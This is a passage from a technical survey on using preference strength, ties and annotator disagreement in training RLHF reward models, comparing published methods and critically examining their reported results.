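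Annotators who choose between "slightly" and "much" don't share a unit the way people guessing a weight do. Suppose 74% of people prefer A and all of them cautiously say "slightly better", which counts as 0.8, while the 26% who prefer B all say "much better", which counts as 0 for A. The average label is then 0.59, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.37 instead of the correct 1.05, which binary labels from the same people would have given. In the experiment, the team generated the labels to satisfy the assumption, so the 4.3 points show what graded labels could add if people used the scale perfectly.

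The results with ties were less even. Liu and colleagues kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, using the half-a-win loss:

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, and some mixtures did worse than no ties. Every mixture improved results on held-out pairs from the training dataset by 0.4 to 1.7 points. A model trained only on ties can reach the lowest loss by giving every response the same score, which explains the last row. It is more surprising that 75% ties did so little harm, since only about 8,000 pairs with a winner remained. Either the ties were informative, or most of the pairs with a winner weren't needed.

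In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, such as whether A is preferred to B more strongly than C is to D, instead of grades. They use the weaker pair's reward gap as the margin for the stronger pair. They treat that margin as a fixed number in training because otherwise the model could lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference.

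This removes the need to define "slightly", though a person would have to read four responses to give one label. Chittepu and colleagues adapted DPO and used scores and judgments from language models instead of people. One version of their method picked the preferred response in held-out pairs about 8 points more often than the nearest alternative, but a model trained with a different version wrote better responses. They explain that a model can gain accuracy on weak preferences while losing it on strong ones, which may make its writing worse. Benchmark accuracy can hide this loss because it counts weak and strong preferences equally.

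### Ratings, choices and strengths from the same people

*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers a cleaner test with human labels, because the same annotators gave both ratings and graded preferences for the same responses. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models in different ways and compared them on RewardBench:

| Training method | Trained from scratch | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
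| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% | – |
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

When the team trained from scratch, adding a margin to the ordinary loss brought no improvement, while scaling the loss added 1.2 points. With scaling, training on preferences worked about as well as training on ratings. The team concludes that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them.

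Using both kinds of label gave the best result. The score fell to 92.9% when the team converted the ratings into pairs for the second stage instead, so the direct preferences seem to contain information that the ratings don't. Models trained on annotators' written justifications did worse, reaching at most 88.4%, compared with 90.0% for a model of the same type that learned only which response won.

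The differences are small, and some of them could come from how the team chose its models. For each method, it tried three learning rates and reported the saved version with the highest RewardBench score, so it used the same benchmark to select the models and to test them. With scaling, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 83.5% on difficult chat questions but fell from 97.9% to 96.0% on reasoning.

Cleaning the labels raised the score about as much as using preference strength did. The best score, 93.7%, fell to 92.7% when the team put back the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3% when it also stopped removing outlying labels.

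The advantage of using preference strength almost disappeared in finished language models. The team trained three models with DPO, using the ordinary, margin and scaled losses respectively. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judges responses to 500 difficult prompts, the models scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. On AlpacaEval, they scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0%, with a standard error of 1.7.

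### Do learned thresholds do better?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their threshold method with the three older ways of using strength. They trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference, and tested them on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. That makes 12 comparisons for each loss:

| Loss | Average accuracy | Times it came first |
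|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, same distances on both sides | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| Thresholds, penalty summed over every threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Thresholds, different distances on each side | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The best version scored 1.8 points higher than the scaled loss on average, with a slightly larger lead on HelpSteer2 than on HelpSteer3-Preference. But the other two threshold methods did worse than scaling and margins, so learning the thresholds isn't enough by itself. It makes sense that symmetric thresholds worked better, because if software shuffles the responses, "A much better" and "B much better" should express equally strong preferences, and separate thresholds only make it easier for the model to fit noise.

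The thresholds that separate small preferences from near-equality settled early in training, and the outer ones took longer. With a light penalty, they moved in sudden jumps. The scores became less reliable during these jumps, so the team excluded models saved at those moments.

The reward models also learned to predict how strong a preference was. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, the predicted grade was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. These results are weaker than they look, because a model that always predicted zero would be within one level on the roughly 55% of HelpSteer2 pairs labeled "slightly better" or zero.

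The main results don't include the ordinary binary loss. In a separate analysis, a Llama model trained with it made 433 errors on RewardBench, compared with 282 for the symmetric threshold model, which would be a gain of about 5 percentage points. But the category scores in the main results imply around 400 errors or more for the threshold model, so the figure of 282 may come from a different run.

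Afsharrad and colleagues emphasise that the errors also got smaller, with the average gap on wrongly ranked pairs falling from 3.8 to 0.5. Smaller errors would be useful in reinforcement learning, where a score that is wrong by a wide margin can reinforce bad behaviour. But the penalty on the thresholds keeps all the scores small. Dividing the binary model's scores by a constant would shrink its errors in the same way, so the comparison would be more informative if it measured errors relative to each model's typical gap.

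Another of their experiments gives a reason to doubt that the exact grade matters much. They shifted every training label by one level, up or down at random, which blurred the strengths of preference but left most of the winners unchanged. The model trained on these labels scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. This may show, as the team argues, that the method tolerates miscalibrated annotators. It also suggests that the model got most of its information from which response won.

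When the team shifted only 75% of the labels, the score was 80.8%. Less noise shouldn't lower the score more, so chance alone can apparently move a result by nearly 4 points. That is about twice the average lead over the scaled loss, and the paper used a single random seed.

### Inferring strength from behaviour

A quick answer may also indicate a strong preference, but response time depends on reading speed and text length as well. ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, therefore compares response times only within groups, such as choices by the same annotator. It uses only the order of the times, not their exact values.

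Training then favours larger score gaps for the comparisons ranked as stronger. For two comparisons with gaps g₁ and g₂, where the first is stronger, the probability of the observed ranking is

P = e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last and so keeps the real gaps positive. If a quick choice has a gap of 1.7 and a slow one a gap of 0.5, the loss −log P is 0.87. If the gaps are swapped, it is 1.76. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same either way. When a group has only one comparison, the method reduces to that ordinary loss, so a developer can mix in pairs that have no strength information.

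With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the ordinary loss using 61% to 83% of the data. The results were different on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of language model responses and marked each preference as slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with 30 random seeds and tested them on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark:

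| Source of strength | Change from the ordinary loss |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 points |
| Slight or clear, as stated by the annotator | +0.6 points, not significant (p = 0.41) |
| Response time | no improvement |

Response time may have failed because the workers also rated separate qualities and wrote justifications, so the recorded time included much more than the choice. Stated strength was also at a disadvantage, because the method needs slight and clear preferences in the same group, and the labels were unevenly split between the two.

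Agreement worked best, but it is also the most expensive signal. It matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs but needs four labels per pair, so a project that normally collects one would have to buy about 280 labels for every 100 it buys now. A project that already collects several labels per pair gets the signal at no extra cost, and could also use it as a soft label, with a 3–1 split as a target of 0.75.

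### How large is the gain with human labels?

Strength labels probably add between zero and two points to a reward model's benchmark accuracy. The 1.2-point gain from scaling in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and the 0.6-point gain in MultiPref are both small enough to be chance. Learned thresholds may add 5 points, but that figure comes from one pair of models with an unexplained error count. None of these experiments shows that strength labels lead to a better language model, and results from the three DPO models suggest that any such effect is small.

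## What happens when the criterion is subjective?

A graded label records how strongly one person prefers a response, but not whether others agree. This matters most for subjective criteria, where people can give opposite answers without anyone being wrong.

### Weak preferences and strong splits

Suppose five annotators compare the two notes to Marta on a scale from −2 ("B much better") to 2 ("A much better"). If all five answer "about the same", the average is 0. If three people who value warmth answer "A much better" and two who value directness answer "B much better", the average is 0.4. A project that rounds its averages to whole numbers, as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 team did, records 0 in both cases.

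A developer would want to treat these cases differently, because a chatbot can write either note if everyone is indifferent, but either note will disappoint at least two of the five people if they are split.

A binary choice also hides the difference, because five indifferent people who have to guess will split 3–2 one way or the other 62.5% of the time.

If only one person judges a comparison, a finer scale records that person's preference in more detail but doesn't show whether others share it. The label "A much better" could come from a group in which everyone prefers A or from one in which half the people prefer B just as strongly.

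When the criterion is subjective, the developer needs several annotators per pair, and small panels still often miss disagreement. If people divide evenly between two outputs, three annotators will all choose the same one 25% of the time, and five will do so 6% of the time. If a fifth of people prefer the second output, a panel of five will include none of those people 33% of the time.

### How often do annotators prefer opposite responses?

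The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one annotator had a clear rather than slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
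| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Choose a response or a tie, and mark the preference as slight or significant | Score both responses from 1 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with clear preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

For HelpSteer2, the team treated a score difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a clear one.

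Both kappas are far below the 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference, although all three use the same squared penalty. Filtering helped to raise the HelpSteer3 figure and probably explains much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, put back the HelpSteer2 pairs that the public release had left out for high disagreement. An agreement rate calculated after filtering is a poor measure of how subjective the task was.

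The 39% includes pairs where one person strongly preferred A and another slightly preferred B. Only 11% of MultiPref pairs had clear preferences on both sides. Both figures would rise with more annotators per pair, because each additional annotator might disagree with the others.

To find out why people disagreed, the team developed ten categories from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could belong to several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

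| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to act as a database server, one response introduces itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
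| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for a beginner | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Asked how to physically discipline a pet, one response objects and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum that one response declines and the other interprets | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
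| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prompt's claim about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong answer to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators as a group often favour longer responses, but some consistently want shorter ones. Errors played a part in only 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, while factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than three-quarters. The team concludes that most disagreement reflects individual taste and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

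The percentages are rough. With samples of 50 or 100 pairs, a share of 20% is uncertain by about 8 to 11 points either way, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the categories (kappa just under 0.6). Verbosity is also an easy cause to name, because two responses nearly always differ in length.

### Reward models on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't give two responses similar scores when annotators are split between them, though similar scores would reflect the disagreement. One model that they trained to predict HelpSteer2 scores gave an average gap of 1.34 on pairs with clear preferences on both sides. This was much closer to the gap of 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner than to the gap of 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

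Bradley–Terry models still couldn't identify the pairs that divided people when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote. Contradictory labels should pull the scores for those pairs together, but the models became less confident on all kinds of pairs. On MultiPref, the average probability given to the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67% where annotators agreed on a winner and from 66% to 58% where they agreed on a tie.

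The team's alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response. One version gives response A a normal distribution with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and does the same for B. The difference r_A − r_B then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between people's opinions of the two responses. In training, the team sets ρ higher when more annotators called the pair a tie.

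A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each answer is close to the share of annotators who gave it. If the means are equal, the spread alone separates indifference from a split:

| Standard deviation of r_A − r_B | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Clear preference, either way |
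|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | under 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

A second version predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 are both likely.

The team measured how well each model found strong splits with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with a strong split gets a higher "split" score than a randomly chosen pair without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the team treated a smaller score gap as a sign of a split.

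| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model beat the best Bradley–Terry model by 0.16 on each dataset. Predicting the spread did not reduce accuracy at picking the preferred response, but predicting the share of each score reduced it by about 2 points.

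An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak. It means that, given one split pair and one other pair, the model would identify the split one about 62% of the time. Only about 55 of the 500 test pairs would be strong splits, so the AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.08.

The comparison also overstates the new method's advantage, because an AUROC below 0.5 is still informative if the signal is reversed. Nemotron, a much larger reward model from NVIDIA, scored 0.400 on MultiPref, so its score gaps tended to be larger on the split pairs. Treating a large gap as a sign of disagreement would raise its AUROC to 0.600, nearly as high as the distributional model's. One plausible reason is that features such as length and formatting strongly affect the scores and also divide people.

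Like ordinary reward models, AI judges treat pairs that divide annotators much like pairs they agree on. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. Judging this way can penalise a model for a sensible policy. The team used its distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always favoured complying. In another six, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that response lost five times. The team recommends removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks.

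### Do the answers reflect opinions at all?

Zhang and colleagues attribute most splits to taste, but their analysis includes no repeated judgments, so it can't show how many people would give the same answer again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers need to know this before deciding how to combine labels. The contradictory PRISM ratings described earlier come from the same paper.

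People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same policy question months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Survey researchers think people give such answers, known as non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which is hard to explain by any preference.

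People form other preferences only when someone asks, as when they chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. A PRISM participant rated a neutral answer to "Do you think Kanye is a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind at the time.

Wording can have the same effect. Ghafouri and colleagues tested three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's harm ratings for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. These differences cancelled out for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, which averaged 48 and 49, but not for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which averaged 80 and 65. Adding annotators would average out the differences in the app ratings but wouldn't remove the gap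 between the reactor ratings.

Annotators may understand the criterion differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each might repeat their answers perfectly, so test–retest consistency can't reveal the difference. To find it, researchers have to interview annotators or look for questions that particular groups answer in unexpected ways.

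### The 18.6% figure

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. It reports that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators did not compare items or see a model's responses. The prompts were deliberately borderline, with a target of 64% from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

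Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person, and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random

They then split the annotators at the median ratio into a consistent half and an inconsistent half. To imitate a typical project, they repeatedly drew five annotators from one of the halves or from the whole group, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

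According to the appendix, the label flipped for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the consistent half of the annotators voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Only the combined total of 28 prompts comes close to 18.6%, so filtering out the inconsistent annotators seems to have changed about 11% of labels. Borderline prompts flip easily, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary data.

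The ratio is also a questionable measure of consistency because it compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a question about prevention to a request for instructions. An annotator who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be reading carefully, but could have a higher ratio than someone who gives all five an 80 because of the topic. Uniformly high ratings like these might explain why the consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The team instead takes the difference as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be permissive.

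Li, Mire and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same ratings as a difference in values. Annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts. But AI models predicted a person's ratings better when adapted to that person, which shouldn't happen if people answered at random. Some of this improvement may come from learning how harshly each person rates rather than what they value.

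Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their categories depend on a researcher's judgment of whether a stable preference is plausible, and people's reasoning can't be observed directly. They tested wording with seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. They also don't know whether filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model. Their estimates of how often people contradict themselves on similar PRISM items range from 20% in the main text to 55% in an appendix.

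No published reply to the paper seems to have appeared yet, but the team answers some likely objections in it. One is that existing statistical models could account for the inconsistency by giving each annotator or item its own noise level. The team responds that a noise level can't separate an answer with no opinion behind it from one that depends on the wording, and that these need different remedies. Another objection is that annotators were just careless, but the team says that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

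The authors also accept that comparing two concrete responses is often easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their evidence is therefore a reason to test side-by-side labels for the same problems, but it doesn't prove that those labels have them.

### When a confident style hides errors

Agreement among annotators can also be misleading. If they all trust a confident tone, they will agree but may still be wrong about the facts.

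In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated model outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had much less effect.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them in assertive text. They also thought cautious outputs contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68.

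The researchers' checks were not fully independent, since they had proposed the hypothesis. The experiment also used ratings, and its models are now long outdated.

Later evidence from side-by-side votes points the same way. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, took votes from Arena and had GPT-4-Turbo score each response on 29 properties, including errors. They then estimated the chance that people would prefer a response that was better on one property and equal on all others:

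| The response has fewer | Chance that people prefer it | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

People barely penalised minor and moderate errors. They disliked responses that stated the model's limits, and when they had expressed an opinion, they preferred responses that supported it.

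The evidence for GPT-4-Turbo's apparent advantage is partly circular, because it had identified the errors itself. Arena's users may also have had no way to spot them, since people often ask questions they can't answer themselves. But whatever the reason for their votes, a reward model trained on them would learn little about avoiding moderate errors. As models improve, their remaining errors are likely to be harder for non-experts to notice.

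### Can better questions help?

One remedy is to replace the overall question with several narrower ones. In *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare responses separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each criterion, annotators could choose A, B, "both good" or "both bad", and they had to explain every judgment.

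Asking about each quality separately can show why annotators disagree. All five annotators might agree that note A is warmer and note B more direct, but still split on which is better overall. Their disagreement would then be about how much each quality matters.

This works only if annotators can judge each criterion separately. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing some responses with the wrong prompt. Annotators rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression had apparently influenced their other answers. Agreement was highest on whether a response refused to answer (0.94 on a chance-corrected measure) and lowest on factual errors (0.64), so questions that annotators can answer from the text alone seem more reliable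 than those that require research.

The order of the questions may matter too. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of synthetic speech in ten Indian languages. Listeners first chose the better recording overall. The software locked that answer before showing them questions about six qualities, such as expressiveness and background noise. This was meant to capture an immediate judgment and stop listeners from changing it to fit their detailed answers.

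A statistical model predicted the overall choice from the six detailed answers with 86.1% accuracy, even in languages it hadn't trained on. The team sees this as a sign that listeners use stable criteria. But someone who has just committed to recording A may favour A on every quality, which would also make the overall choice easy to predict. Locking the overall answer stops the detailed questions from influencing it, but doesn't stop it from influencing the detailed answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* asked for detailed scores first, so those scores could have influenced the overall preference. Anand and colleagues didn't test an unlocked version, so it isn't known whether locking changed anyone's answer. Having different people answer the overall and detailed questions would avoid both problems but would cost more.

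Written reasons help show how annotators understood the question. If one writes "more informative" and another writes "kinder", they probably interpreted "helpful" differently. Reasons are less useful for checking whether a preference is real, since people can write fluent explanations for choices they never made.

Repeated items are a better test of that. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, after at least 20 other items and preferably in a later session. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

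They also suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is too few to judge an individual and a poor basis for dismissing anyone. Someone who repeats 15 of 20 choices has a measured consistency of 75%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Pooling the 500 repeats across the whole project would narrow this to about 4 points either way, which is enough to estimate how reliable the task is.

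### Model the disagreement or rewrite the question?

Developers should model disagreement when annotators understand the question the same way and give the same answers when asked again, but still prefer opposite responses. If some people reliably want the warm note to Marta and others the direct one, an average score can't represent both preferences. A distributional reward model can flag the pair, and the chatbot can then offer both notes or learn which kind a particular user likes.

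If annotators interpret the criterion differently, the question needs rewriting. When they compare two notes asking someone to stop playing the piano at ten, "Which note is better?" could mean which is kinder or which is more likely to work. Modelling that disagreement as a difference in values would train the chatbot on a misunderstanding of the question.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the user's prompt is ambiguous. If a user asks the model to act as a database server, annotators can't tell from the prompt whether the user wants a description or a simulation, and rewording the annotation question won't resolve this. The developer can give annotators more context about the user, or train the model to ask the user for clarification.

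Disagreements about refusals often need a policy decision. A company may decide that its model should never recommend hitting a pet, even if half the annotators prefer the response that lists ways to do it. Disagreements about facts need an expert or a reliable source. If annotators change their own answers from one week to the next, they may not disagree with each other in any consistent way, and the developer can treat the pair as near-equal or leave it out.

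Rewriting the question can also make annotators agree where users don't. If the guidelines tell annotators to reward warmth, all five may choose note A, raising inter-annotator agreement to 100%, even though two of them would still rather receive the direct note.
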